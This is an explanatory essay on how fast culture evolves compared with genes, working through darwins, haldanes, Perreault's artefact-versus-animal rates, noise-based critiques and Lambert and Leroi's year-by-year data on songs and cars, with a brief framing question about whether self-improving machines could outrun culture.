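# How fast culture evolves compared with genes, and what the difference implies for competition with self-improving machines

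## What is being compared, and in what units

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what people learn from one another, such as words, tools, recipes, songs and rules of conduct. Biologists and anthropologists study it alongside genetic evolution, the change over time in the DNA that organisms inherit from their parents. The two processes have a similar structure and happen at the same time in human populations. Culture is often said to evolve faster, and English is a common example. Geoffrey Chaucer could not have held a conversation with an English speaker of the 1970s, although some twenty generations link them and each could talk with the next. Dawkins (1976), in *The Selfish Gene*, used this case to argue that language changes at a rate "orders of magnitude faster" than genes do.

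Some writers argue that if culture outran genes because it is a faster form of inheritance, then machines that can copy and improve themselves will outrun culture in the same way. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "faster" means, and people have used the word for at least three different quantities.

### Two kinds of inheritance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection: the members of a population vary, the variation makes some of them fitter than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness. None of these conditions mentions DNA, so we can ask whether culture meets them too.

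In genetic inheritance, variation comes from copying errors in DNA (mutations) and from the reshuffling of the parents' DNA in sexual reproduction. Mutations arise regardless of what the organism needs. Transmission is vertical, from parent to offspring, so each step takes decades in humans. Selection occurs when carriers of certain variants leave more offspring, which makes those variants more common.

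The cultural counterpart of a gene variant is a cultural variant. This is a piece of socially learned information, such as a word, a technique or a norm, that can differ between people. Some variation comes from copying mistakes, as it does in genes, but people also deliberately change what they learned before passing it on. For example, an arrow-maker who thinks a longer point would fly better makes one and teaches that version to apprentices. Researchers call this guided variation, and Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gives it as one of two reasons to expect culture to evolve fast. The other is that people learn from teachers and uncles (oblique transmission) and from their own generation (horizontal transmission) as well as from their parents, so a variant can spread through a population much as an epidemic does. Selection among cultural variants happens when people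 remember, prefer or imitate some of them more than others.

Cultural evolution does not require human beings. Dawkins describes P. F. Jenkins's work on the saddleback, a songbird that lives on islands off New Zealand. The males on one island had about nine songs between them, and each male sang one or a few. Jenkins compared fathers with sons and found that the songs were not inherited genetically. Young males learned them from the neighbours around their territories. Occasionally a bird changed a song by mistake, by shifting the pitch of a note, repeating or dropping a note, or joining parts of two songs. Younger birds then copied the new version accurately, and it stayed stable for years. Jenkins called these changes "cultural mutations". Dawkins's account shows variation and transmission but gives less evidence of selection, since it doesn't show any song gaining singers because of how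 it sounded.

### Replicators

Dawkins used the word *replicator* for genes and for anything that plays the same role elsewhere. A replicator is anything that leaves copies of itself, with variations that affect how many further copies each one leaves. This definition adds variation to the one Dawkins gave six years later in *The Extended Phenotype*, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", because something that produced only identical copies would multiply without evolving. According to Dawkins, successful replicators have longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity. The longevity of any single copy matters least. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in Dawkins's head will last as long as he does, but the tune will probably be around for centuries.

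Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* for a cultural replicator. The word caught on with the public, but the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that scholars have largely abandoned memetics, the research programme built on it, and that some of its insights survive in other approaches. The main one is dual-inheritance theory, which treats genes and culture as two interacting systems. "Cultural variant" is the safer term because it does not assume that culture comes in discrete pieces that people copy faithfully.

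Dawkins himself admitted to being "on shaky ground" about how faithfully ideas are copied, because a scientist who hears an idea and passes it on will usually alter it somewhat. Apparently, sloppy copying does not have to stop culture from evolving by selection. The standard measure of resemblance between parents and offspring is heritability, the slope of the line that relates the offspring's trait to the parents' trait. Perfect copying gives a slope of 1 if the environment adds no variation, but selection can work with any positive slope, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. So one can compare how fast genes and culture evolve without first settling whether an idea is a replicator in the strict sense.

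The claim about competition is that a new kind of replicator tends to take over and start its own evolution, which need not benefit the old kind. On this view, a new kind that also evolves faster may displace the slower kind it first depended on.

Dawkins applied the first half of this to culture. He argued that genes built brains, that cultural variants could multiply in those brains, and that a "much faster" evolution then began there. A difference in speed is not enough to make the case for displacement, and the speed being compared must also be the relevant one.

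### Three speeds

Fast evolution can mean a high rate of trait change, which is how quickly the thing itself becomes different. For example, trait change occurs if the average heel on new women's shoes goes from five centimetres to six over ten years. The changes in English since Chaucer are also trait change.

Another measure is the rate of copying. Dawkins suggested gauging the spread of a popular tune by counting the people who whistle it in the street. A hit song can reach a million people within a week without a note changing, so copying can be very fast while the rate of trait change is zero.

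People also have in mind growth in share, the rate at which one kind takes up more of a limited resource at the expense of others. Oat milk that goes from a twentieth of a supermarket's milk shelf to a fifth has grown in share. Dawkins thought cultural variants compete mostly for time, because a brain can attend to only one or a few things at once, but also for radio and television time, billboards, newspaper columns and library shelves. A variant's share depends on how fast it grows relative to its rivals, so fast copying does not guarantee a growing share. Two brands that both double their sales in a year split the market as before, and a slow copier gains share if its rivals are even slower.

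DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *How fast is fast?*, compiled standardised rates of change in population size and in traits for a wide range of species. Traits changed on average at about a quarter of the rate at which population size was changing at the same time, and generally at no more than two thirds of it. They also found no relationship between the two rates across systems, so fast growth in a population was not a reliable sign that its traits were changing quickly. These data describe organisms, and culture might behave differently.

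Published work uses the phrase "the pace of cultural evolution" for different things. *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, a paper on complexity and cities, uses it for how quickly things spread through space and time: thousands of years for farming and urban life, months for a new electronic gadget. Perreault has the same phrase in his title, but he measures the dimensions of artefacts, such as the length of stone points and the thickness of pots. If half a country buys a phone within a year, the phone has spread fast, but one would have to measure phones to know whether they are changing fast.

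Which speed matters depends on the argument. The claim about displacement concerns how fast shares change, but the two standard units for evolutionary rates, the darwin and the haldane, measure how fast traits change.

### The darwin

Comparing the speeds of cultural and genetic evolution requires a unit of measurement, because individual examples can make either one look faster. Perreault notes that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while the bodies of Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next. Those two cases alone would suggest that genes evolve faster.

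The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin in 1949. One darwin is a change in a trait by a factor of *e* (about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms) per million years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / time in millions of years

Here x₁ is the average size of the trait at the start and x₂ the average at the end. Suppose a type of arrowhead lengthens from 40 to 42 millimetres in 100 years. The natural logarithm of 42 is 3.738 and that of 40 is 3.689, and the difference between the unrounded values is about 0.0488. A hundred years is 0.0001 million years, so the rate is 0.0488 divided by 0.0001, or about 488 darwins.

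Because the measure uses logarithms, it records proportional change. A house that grows from 40 to 42 metres in a century changes at 488 darwins, the same rate as the arrowheads, because both have grown by five per cent. Researchers can therefore compare arrowheads, houses and jawbones on one scale. If the arrowheads had shrunk, the rate would be negative, though researchers studying pace usually drop the minus sign.

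A rate of 488 darwins would be unremarkable, even slow, for a real arrowhead. Among the rates that Perreault collected, the maximum length of Woodland-period stone points from the American Bottom, a stretch of Mississippi floodplain, changed at 110 to 21,895 darwins. Haldane's figure for fossil horses was about 40 millidarwins, or 0.04 darwins. A rate of 488 darwins is about twelve thousand times higher, but the two can't be compared directly because Haldane's intervals were 5 to 14 million years long, and measured rates fall as the interval gets longer.

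A rate of 488 darwins for an arrowhead describes only the century in which it was measured, though a rate that large is easy to misread as a forecast. An arrowhead that kept it up for a million years would grow by a factor with more than 200 digits.

A rate in darwins also depends on whether the measurement is a length, an area or a volume. If the arrowhead grows by five per cent in length, width and thickness alike, its length changes at 488 darwins and its volume at three times that, about 1,464, although both figures describe the same growth. Comparisons in darwins therefore have to use measurements of the same dimension, such as two lengths.

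### The haldane, and the trouble with generations

Haldane had doubts about his unit when he proposed it. If evolution depends on selection, he wrote, the generation seems a more suitable measure of time than the year. And the natural yardstick for the amount of change is the spread already present in the population, because that spread is the raw material on which selection works. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, takes both points up in a unit that he had named the haldane in 1993. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. (The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their average; in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of it.)

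rate in haldanes = (change in the average / standard deviation) / number of generations

Gingerich calculates the average and standard deviation from logarithms of the measurements; the darwin also uses logarithms. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations in 10 generations is 0.5 / 10, or 0.05 haldanes. The haldane avoids the problem of dimensions because the standard deviation of volume scales up along with the change in volume.

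Gingerich uses human height as an example, giving an average of 170.7 centimetres for his own generation and 171.6 for his students'. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate is 0.1 haldanes. Gingerich does not claim that the students' genes had changed, and he says that better nutrition could account for the whole difference. Both units measure how much a trait changed but not why, so attributing a change to genes or culture requires separate evidence.

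Converting a rate measured in years to haldanes requires the generation time, the average time from one copy to the copies made from it. Biologists can usually estimate this for animals, and it varies widely. *Postnatal growth rate varies with latitude in range‐expanding geese* puts the generation time of barnacle geese at 7.5 years, so thirty years is four generations. The house mice in *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* have a generation time of 263 days, so thirty years is nearly forty-two generations.

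A rate in haldanes is as uncertain as the generation time used to calculate it. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* covers 25 bird populations that had shifted events such as egg-laying and arrival to earlier dates, at a median of 0.022 standard deviations a year. That median equals 0.044 haldanes if a generation lasts two years and 0.088 if it lasts four. Rates in darwins don't depend on generation time, because the formula uses only calendar time. *Life history change in response to fishing and an introduced predator*, on a small fish of Lake Victoria, gives rates only in darwins because nobody had estimated the generation time of the Ugandan populations, and there were signs that it had changed dramatically during the study period.

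Cultural change is hard to measure in haldanes, partly because of the data and partly because it is unclear what counts as a generation. Suppose the arrowheads that went from 40 to 42 millimetres over a century had, at any one time, a standard deviation of about a tenth of their length. The shift is then about half a standard deviation. If makers learn from their parents' generation, and a generation is 20 years, as Perreault assumes in one of his checks, the century holds five generations and the rate is 0.1 haldanes. If apprentices become teachers after ten years, the rate is 0.05, and if each year's makers copy last year's points, it is 0.005. The rate in haldanes therefore varies twentyfold depending on how a generation is defined, while the rate in darwins is 488 in every case.

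Perreault chose darwins partly for this reason, and partly because archaeologists often do not report standard deviations. The unit suits a contest in which both sides change over the same years. When the climate shifts, a population has to keep up in calendar time, however many rounds of copying that takes. But a rate in darwins does not show whether a system changes a lot with each round of copying or changes a little and copies more often. That difference may matter more than the total rate when applying the lesson to a new kind of replicator.

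The remaining questions are how much the speeds of cultural and genetic evolution differ when researchers measure the same kind of speed over comparable periods, and whether we can learn anything about machines from that difference.

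## Archaeological artefacts compared with animal bodies

Before 2012, the claim that culture evolves faster than genes rested on examples. Perreault found no systematic comparison of the two, so he used published measurements to compare 573 rates of change for artefacts with 503 for animal bodies. The rates are all in darwins and describe only trait change.

### What went into the comparison

The artefact rates come from archaeologists' reports, nearly all on North America. About half describe arrowheads and spear points made of stone, brass, iron or steel, and about a quarter describe pots. The rest include longhouses, pit dwellings, hearths, glass beads, window panes, clay pipe stems and a printer's type from Annapolis. Perreault used only measurements along one dimension, such as length or thickness.

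Perreault also needed series in which later objects descend from earlier ones. If one people leaves a valley and another moves in with different pots, the pots in the ground change abruptly although nobody has changed how they make pots. He therefore used only cases where the archaeologists who published the measurements believed that one population had lived there throughout.

The animal rates come from data sets that biologists had already analysed, with 220 rates from fossils and 283 from more recent animals. Perreault left out laboratory populations and populations that people had disturbed, so his animal sample reflects evolution with little human interference. He also left out comparisons between sister populations alive at the same time, because these measure how far the two have diverged from each other but not how far either has changed from its ancestor.

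The mean rates of the two samples are fairly close, at 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, a ratio of about 1.5. The standard deviation of each sample is several times its mean. The fastest artefact rate, for the length of iron and steel points in Saskatchewan, is 614,969 darwins, which would lengthen a point by 85 per cent in a year. The fastest animal rate is about half as high. The slowest rates are 7 darwins for artefacts and 0.003 for animals. Animal rates can be this low because fossils can lie millions of years apart, while no series of pots or longhouses covers such a long period. This difference in time span makes the simple averages hard to interpret.

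### Why rates fall as the interval grows

Gingerich showed in 1983 that evolutionary rates depend heavily on the measurement interval, the time between the two observations. Biologists who compare animals a few years apart get high rates, and palaeontologists who compare fossils millions of years apart get low ones. In the title of his 1984 reply, Stephen Jay Gould called the resulting curve "a psychological and mathematical artifact", and biologists are still arguing about it.

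Part of the fall is real, because traits reverse. If the potters of a village make their pot walls 5 per cent thicker over ten years, and their successors undo the change over the next ten, an archaeologist with pots from the start, middle and end will find a rate of about 4,900 darwins in each decade, while one with pots from only the start and end will find zero.

Change also has limits. A cooking pot with walls a metre thick is useless, and a jaw has to fit the rest of the skull. The rate is the amount of change divided by the number of years, so once the change stops growing, the rate falls as the years increase.

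Error produces the same pattern even when nothing changes. Suppose the walls stay the same, but two small samples of broken pots happen to differ by 2 per cent. The calculated rate is about 20,000 darwins if the samples are a year apart, and about 20 if they are a thousand years apart.

Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, report that high rates also appear deep in the fossil record wherever the interval is short. This is a good reason to doubt that recent changes, which we can observe over short intervals, show higher rates because evolution is speeding up. They find that rates of DNA change and of species formation also fall as the interval lengthens. They also note that a rate in darwins equals a trait's speed at a given moment only if the trait moves steadily in one direction, which few traits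 do for long.

Perreault found that rates of change in artefacts also fall as the interval grows. This helps to explain why technology seems to change faster in recent periods, because older material tends to come with longer intervals. In his data, artefacts ten times as old have rates about 44 per cent lower, and the longer intervals account for at least part of that difference. In *Are Changes in Rates of Technological Change Robust to Error?*, Paige and Perreault (2023) examine the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages. Even where raw data suggest a shift in the rate of technological change, they become much less certain of its date and size once they allow for biases in the record.

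### The gap at equal intervals

To compare artefacts and animals over the same interval, Perreault plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval and fitted one line to the artefacts and another to the animals. He used a linear mixed model, a kind of regression that accounts for the similarity between measurements from the same series. Iroquoian pots from New York supply 77 of his rates and Portuguese bowls supply one, and an ordinary regression would treat the 77 as independent evidence. The mixed model lets each series sit above or below the common line by its own amount.

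With the interval *t* in millions of years, his coefficients give these lines:

artefacts: ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 ln t

animals: ln(rate) = −1.378 − 0.793 ln t

Subtracting the second from the first gives the logarithm of the ratio between them, so

artefact rate / animal rate = exp(3.088 + 0.194 ln t)

For an interval of 20 years, *t* is 0.00002 and its logarithm is −10.82. Multiplying by 0.194 gives −2.10, and adding 3.088 gives 0.99. *e* to the power of 0.99 is about 2.7, so a typical artefact changes about 2.7 times as fast as a typical animal body over this interval.

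| Interval | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio | Change in artefacts | Change in animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 years | about 3,600 | about 1,350 | 2.7 | 7.5% | 2.7% |
| 100 years | about 1,380 | about 375 | 3.7 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.85 | 5.7 | 42% | 6.3% |

Perreault published the rates in darwins for one year and 1,000 years, and the rows between them are calculated from his coefficients. The ratio grows by a factor of about 1.56 for each tenfold increase in the interval. It shrinks at shorter intervals, and the lines meet at an interval of about six weeks, over which both artefacts and animals change by about 1 per cent.

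Even within one data set, there is no single figure for how much faster culture evolves, because the ratio is larger over a millennium than over one year. A writer can therefore make the difference look smaller or larger by choosing which interval to quote.

Haldane's fossil horses, at about 0.04 darwins, seemed so slow beside the lengthening arrowhead because their change was measured over a much longer interval. Perreault's line for animals gives 0.041 darwins at an interval of ten million years, so the horses were changing at an ordinary pace for animals measured over that long. The arrowhead, at 488 darwins, changed slightly faster than a typical animal body measured over a century and about a third as fast as a typical artefact measured over the same interval.

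The lines show typical rates, and individual rates scatter widely around them. Judging by the variances that Perreault reports, individual rates commonly differ from the line by a factor of about four in either direction, which is larger than the gap between the lines at 20 years. If the two groups scatter alike, a randomly chosen artefact trait would change faster than a randomly chosen animal trait about 70 per cent of the time over 20 years, and about 80 per cent of the time over 1,000. We should therefore expect occasional cases like the finches that changed faster than Japanese swords.

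The fossils might also tilt the animal line, since the animal rates fall into two clusters, with the fossils at the long intervals. Perreault refitted the model without the fossils and reports that the gap became larger. However, his coefficients show a larger gap only for intervals longer than about thirty years. They give a ratio of about 1.1 at one year, 2.6 at 20 years, 4.1 at 100 years and 7.7 at 1,000 years. The last figure is doubtful, because without fossils the animal line probably has few observations at such long intervals.

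### Change per human generation

The comparison in calendar time is hard to apply to human bodies, because the animal rates over very short intervals come from species that live for months. A human generation is about 20 years, so human genes could not change that fast. For a fairer comparison with human biology, Perreault recalculated the rates as change per generation. He used a 20-year generation for the artefacts and left out the fossils, whose generation times are uncertain.

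The new coefficients give a ratio of exp(3.91 + 0.026 ln t), with *t* still in millions of years. The ratio is about 35 for observations one year apart and about 42 for observations 1,000 years apart. In one human generation, artefacts therefore change roughly 35 to 42 times as much as we would expect from the body of an animal that breeds every 20 years. This gap is far larger than the one in calendar time, and closer to what people usually mean when they say that human culture evolves faster than human genes.

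The figure is only indicative, because the published statistics behind it are inconsistent. Perreault's table gives the main difference as 3.91, with a standard error of 0.02 and a P value of 0.01. (The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference.) An estimate almost two hundred times its standard error would have a P value far below 0.01. The difference in slope is 0.026 with a standard error of 0.15, which is well within the range of chance, but the printed P value is below 0.001. At least some of these numbers must be misprints. If the P value for the main difference is right, its standard error should be about 1.5, and the true gap could be much smaller or much larger than 35.

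The ratio also depends on the choice of 20 years as a cultural generation. With a generation of one year, the ratio would fall to about two. Twenty years is right for comparing changes in artefacts with how much human bodies could change in the same time, but it is little help in estimating how much culture changes each time it is copied.

### The objection from noise

Perreault's method assumes that the falling lines reflect something about evolution, and two groups of biologists have since cast doubt on that. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that measurement error produces most of the fall. They start from the same arithmetic as in the example of the unchanged pots. Every measured change is a true change plus an error, and there is no reason to expect the error to grow with time. Over short intervals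 the true change is small, so most of the measured change is error. Dividing a fixed error by longer intervals gives a curve that starts high and drops steeply.

To see how far this goes, they fitted five sets of biological data, including Gingerich's from 1983, with a formula that has three parts:

rate = h/t + mt + b

The first part is the error divided by time, the second lets the true rate rise or fall steadily with the interval, and the third is a constant rate. The first part accounted for much of the fitted rate at short intervals in all five data sets, while the other two mattered only at long intervals.

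They then shuffled the data by splitting each rate into an amount of change and a time interval, randomly reassigning the amounts to the intervals, and recalculating the rates. A change in water fleas over one summer might be divided by the 98 million years between two dinosaurs. This destroys any real connection between change and time, so a formula that described evolution should then fit badly. In the largest data set, with 5,886 observations of body size, the formula explained 86.9 per cent of the variation in rates in the real data and an average of 85.6 per cent in the shuffled data.

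So the falling curve by itself is very poor evidence about evolution. The underlying changes may still be real, and O'Meara and Beaulieu found that signal outweighed noise in the body-size data at the longest intervals. They did not test artefacts, but the argument depends only on dividing a noisy number by time, so it must apply to artefacts as much as to animal bodies. Perreault's model has no separate term for this noise.

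De Lisle and Svensson (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*. They point out that a plot of rate against time has time on both axes, since the rate is change divided by time. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the rate is always the slope of the amount of change minus one. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the interval, its slope is 0 and the rate falls with a slope of −1. The rate stays level only if change grows in proportion to time, and it rises only if change accelerates, which few evolutionary processes do for long.

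Their most telling example comes from 302 records of animals, mainly long-lived fish under harvesting, over periods shorter than one generation. These periods are too short for evolution from one generation to the next, yet the rates still fall as the interval lengthens, with a slope of −0.83 that is statistically indistinguishable from −1.

De Lisle and Svensson also report that variation in time alone explains more than 99 per cent of the variation in rate–time relationships across six data sets. This percentage describes how the strength of the rate–time relationship varies from one data set to another, not how much of the difference between individual rates comes from the choice of interval. It therefore rests on six points, and the body-size data set dominates the result. Without that data set the figure drops from 99.5 to 39 per cent, so the algebra is a better argument than the percentage.

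Evolutionary rates can also appear to fall over longer timespans because the fossil record is incomplete, which is a different problem from measurement noise. Reijenga and Close (2025), in *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, studied how quickly new genera appeared and old ones vanished in 245 orders of marine animals. They found lower rates in longer-lived orders even when they did not divide by the length of the interval, so the shared denominator could not be responsible. The pattern nearly disappeared once they corrected for gaps in the fossil record.

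### Amounts of change instead of rates

De Lisle and Svensson recommend comparing the amount of change, rather than its rate, with elapsed time, because a rate already has time in its denominator. The amount is the difference between logarithms in the top half of the darwin formula. Adding one to each of Perreault's slopes makes the conversion. The slope for artefacts goes from −0.599 to 0.401, so the amount of change grows as t^0.40. The slope for animals goes from −0.793 to 0.207, so the amount grows as t^0.21. Over an interval a thousand times longer, artefacts change sixteen times as much and animal bodies about four times as much.

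This conversion does not change the ratios between artefacts and animals. At 1,000 years both rates have the same denominator, so 5.7 is the ratio of the amounts of change as well as of the rates. Dividing by time can mislead when a finch measured over one year is compared with a pot measured over a thousand, but it cannot create a gap between two things measured over the same interval.

Noise can still create a false difference in rates if one side is noisier than the other, and this matters much more over short intervals. Over one year, artefacts typically change by 2.2 per cent and animals by 1.5 per cent. Two small samples of pots can easily differ by 2 per cent through luck, so the ratio of 1.5 is very weak evidence. Over 1,000 years the typical changes are 42 and 6.3 per cent, and a measurement error of a few per cent would barely affect that difference. The evidence that culture evolves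 faster is therefore strong over centuries but weak over single years, which limits the use of Perreault's figures in arguments about fast change.

The widening of the gap also looks fairly secure, and it may be even greater than Perreault estimated. De Lisle and Svensson analysed 5,392 records of vertebrate body size, about ten times as many as his whole animal sample, and found that change hardly accumulated over intervals shorter than about 72,000 years. *Three modes of evolution?* (2024) gives a similar account of fossil series, in which changes over a hundred years are as large as changes over a hundred thousand. If animal bodies stay that close to where they started, the gap between them and artefacts widens faster than Perreault's exponent of 0.21 implies.

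An exponent of 0.40 is still far from steady progress. Gingerich gives benchmarks from an experiment by D. S. Falconer, who bred mice for 23 generations. Falconer selected some lines for large size and some for small size, and left others unselected as controls. When we convert Gingerich's slopes into amounts, change grew as t^0.76 in the lines that became larger, t^0.86 in the lines that became smaller, and t^0.16 in the controls. Gingerich also simulated a population that moved up or down at random, in which change grew as t^0.45.

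Perreault's artefacts have an exponent of 0.40, closest to that of the random simulation, and his animals have one of 0.21, closest to that of the unselected mice. Neither looks like a population under constant pressure in one direction. People alter tools on purpose, but their purposes can change, and a longer point that suits one kind of hunting may give way to a shorter one when the game changes. We should not read too much into the match, because De Lisle and Svensson show in simulations that quite different processes can produce the same exponent. But the exponent does show that we cannot extrapolate a short-term rate. Artefacts that change by 2.2 per cent in one year typically change by 15 per cent in a hundred, whereas 2.2 per cent compounded every year for a century would make them almost nine times as large.

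### What the samples miss

Perreault thinks his artefact rates are probably too low over short intervals. When pots in one place change suddenly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the local potters adopted a new style or new people arrived. His rule about continuous populations excludes these doubtful cases, and some of them are likely to be the fastest cultural changes. This problem affects fossils less because a species whose features change quickly usually keeps enough old ones for biologists to recognise it.

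Mixing in the ground has a similar effect. A single layer of soil may hold pots from several generations, and archaeologists sometimes lump layers together. The average blends old and new pots, which hides some of the change. *Time averaging slows down rates of change* (2018) models this effect mathematically for both drift and directional change, then tests it on North American artefacts. The more time the mixed material spans, the lower the rate of change archaeologists observe.

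Some of the change in animal bodies is not genetic, because animals often grow larger or smaller in response to food or temperature. Perreault suggests that this flexibility, called phenotypic plasticity, may account for some of the high animal rates over short intervals. If so, genes change more slowly over those intervals than his rates for animal bodies imply.

These three problems all make culture look slower, relative to genes, than it is, but at least one bias probably works in the other direction. Perreault tried to assemble an unbiased sample, but archaeologists do not choose what to measure at random. His sources include a study of window glass as a dating tool in the Pacific Northwest and a formula for dating tobacco pipes from the Chesapeake. An object is useful for dating only if it changes steadily with time, so those series were almost certain to show change. O'Meara and Beaulieu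 point out that biologists also prefer cases where they expect to find change, and there is no obvious way to tell whether this selection raises the measured rates more for artefacts or for animals.

The comparison is also limited to size. The measured rate is zero if an arrow-maker switches to a better stone but keeps the point the same length, or if a moth changes colour but keeps its wingspan. Perreault assumes that dimensions represent technology about as well as they represent bodies. He leaves open whether his result extends to social norms, institutions, political structures, language or the performance of information technology. Armand Leroi and his colleagues have since disputed the result with year-by-year data on songs, novels and cars.

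## Songs, novels, cars and computers measured year by year

A layer of soil may hold pots from several generations, but pop charts show the week a song became a hit. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues used modern records like these to measure cultural change. They concluded that songs, novels, medical papers and cars do not generally change faster than animal populations, which seems to contradict Perreault.

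According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the four collections held 17,094 songs that entered the Billboard Hot 100, the main American chart, between 1960 and 2010; 2,203 American, Irish and English novels from 1840 to 1890; 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008; and 2,210 fossil-fuel car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010. The science magazine Cosmos reports that the researchers counted each song or car model once and ignored the copies made from it. The rates therefore describe changes in traits and exclude the rate of copying.

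### Turning songs into traits

Some traits of cars are easy to measure, such as engine power and wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. Songs are harder to measure, but in *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015), Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, including Leroi, had already found a way to do it for the same 17,094 songs.

They took a 30-second clip of each song and used software to measure 12 features of its harmony and 14 of its timbre, the quality of sound that distinguishes a piano from a guitar playing the same note. They then sorted these measurements into a vocabulary of musical "words", such as a particular change of chord. Using a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation, they grouped words that tend to occur in the same songs into 16 topics, eight for harmony and eight for timbre. They then described each song by the proportion of it that belonged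 to each topic. The average of each proportion across a year's songs is a trait that can rise or fall, like the average beak depth in a population of finches.

Dominant-seventh chords, which are common in jazz and blues, became about 75 per cent rarer in the charts between 1960 and 2009. Loud, energetic guitar peaked in 1966 and 1985 and was rising again in 2009. Major chords without changes hardly changed in frequency and were the most common harmonic topic in 43 of the 50 years. Mauch and colleagues found bursts of change around 1964, 1983 and 1991, when the music changed four to six times as fast as in the lulls that followed.

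Lambert's group followed scores of traits in each of the four collections. The topics they tracked in novels included "English aristocracy" and "grief and sorrow".

### Which animals, and in which unit

Lambert's group measured rates in haldanes, which divide a change by the variation within the population. Perreault had used darwins, and the choice of unit can make the same change look fast or slow. A 75 per cent fall over 49 years is about 28,000 darwins, roughly 13 times the rate of a typical artefact in Perreault's data over that interval. But suppose that dominant sevenths made up 12 per cent of the average song in 1960, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across songs. The average would have fallen by 9 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation, at only about 0.015 standard deviations a year. Hit songs differ so much from one another that even the near-disappearance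 of a style can be a small change in haldanes.

The result also depends on which animals were chosen. Scientific American lists four: Darwin's finches, the scarlet tiger moth, another moth and a snail. (Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) gives the number as a dozen.) Biologists had studied these animals for decades because they hoped to see evolution happen, and Lambert's group treated their rates as close to the upper limit for organic change. So modern culture was found to change about as fast as some of the fastest-evolving wild animals on record, and it probably changes faster than an ordinary animal evolves.

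The disagreement with Perreault therefore looks smaller than it did at first. On his own trend lines, artefacts change only about 1.5 times as fast as animals over one year, and his animals did not come from a list of those famous for evolving fast.

### How long is a generation of songs?

A rate in haldanes depends on generation time, and Perreault objects to the comparison for this reason. He told Inside Science that the animals in it breed about once a year, while people take decades. He argues that to learn how much faster culture evolves than human biology, we should ask how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as we do.

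Leroi answered that a pop song's offspring are the songs it inspires. Writing, producing and releasing a new song takes roughly a year, so a year seems a reasonable generation time, and a moth that breeds yearly is a fair comparison. But he agreed that even the slowest cultural objects change faster than human biology.

Suppose that a musical trait and a moth's wing both change by 0.05 standard deviations a year. If we use a generation of one year for both, both change at 0.05 haldanes. If we use a human generation of 25 years for the music, it changes at up to 1.25 haldanes. An animal with 25-year generations that changed as much per generation as the moth would change at only 0.05 haldanes, so the music would change up to 25 times as fast.

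The figure of 1.25 applies only if the trait moves in the same direction every year. If it moves up or down at random by 0.05 each year, it will typically be about 0.25 standard deviations from where it started after 25 years, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If something pulls the trait back towards a fixed level, it may be hardly further from its starting point after 25 years than after one.

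A generation of songs may also be longer than a year, because musicians learn from old records as well as new ones. Lenny Kravitz's "Fly Away", from 1998, still had the kind of loud guitars that filled the charts in the 1960s. If nine tenths of a song's features came from songs one year old and a tenth from songs 20 years old, the average generation would be 2.9 years, and a change of 0.05 standard deviations a year would be 0.145 haldanes.

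If Leroi is right that a cultural generation lasts one year, songs change about as much with each round of copying as moths do with each generation. Culture would then evolve faster than human genes mainly because it goes through some 25 rounds of copying in one human generation.

### Are the traits drifting?

Lambert's group also tested whether the traits had changed by chance or under some steady influence. The simplest kind of chance is a random walk, in which a trait is as likely to go up as down each year, wherever it happens to be. A directional force makes moves one way more likely. A stabilising force pulls the trait back towards some level *m*, and we can write it like this:

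next year's value = this year's value + *k*(*m* − this year's value) + chance

If *k* is zero, this is a random walk. If *k* is 0.2 and *m* is 10 per cent, a topic at 15 per cent will on average fall to 14 per cent the next year. ZME Science, a science news site, reports that about a quarter of the cultural traits behaved this way. Many others showed a directional force, and some showed both.

Random variation in small samples can look like a stabilising force. If the novels were spread evenly over the 50 years, there were about 44 a year. The average of 44 novels has a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so two neighbouring years can easily differ by 0.2 standard deviations even if novels in general have not changed. A year with unusually many gloomy books will probably be followed by a more typical one, and the series will seem to be pulled back towards its average. The medical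 journal has about 3,500 articles a year, so its standard error is about nine times smaller and evidence of such a pull is much more convincing.

Leroi thinks the forces come from taste. People like things that are new but not too new, and producers try to please them. Car buyers accepted a slow change from the rounded pickup trucks of the 1940s to today's boxy ones, but Tesla's angular Cybertruck may be too big a jump. In music, guitar rock sounds fresh after a few years without much of it, so it returns to the charts until listeners tire of it again. Lambert's group describe this as cultural selection towards an optimum that shifts over time.

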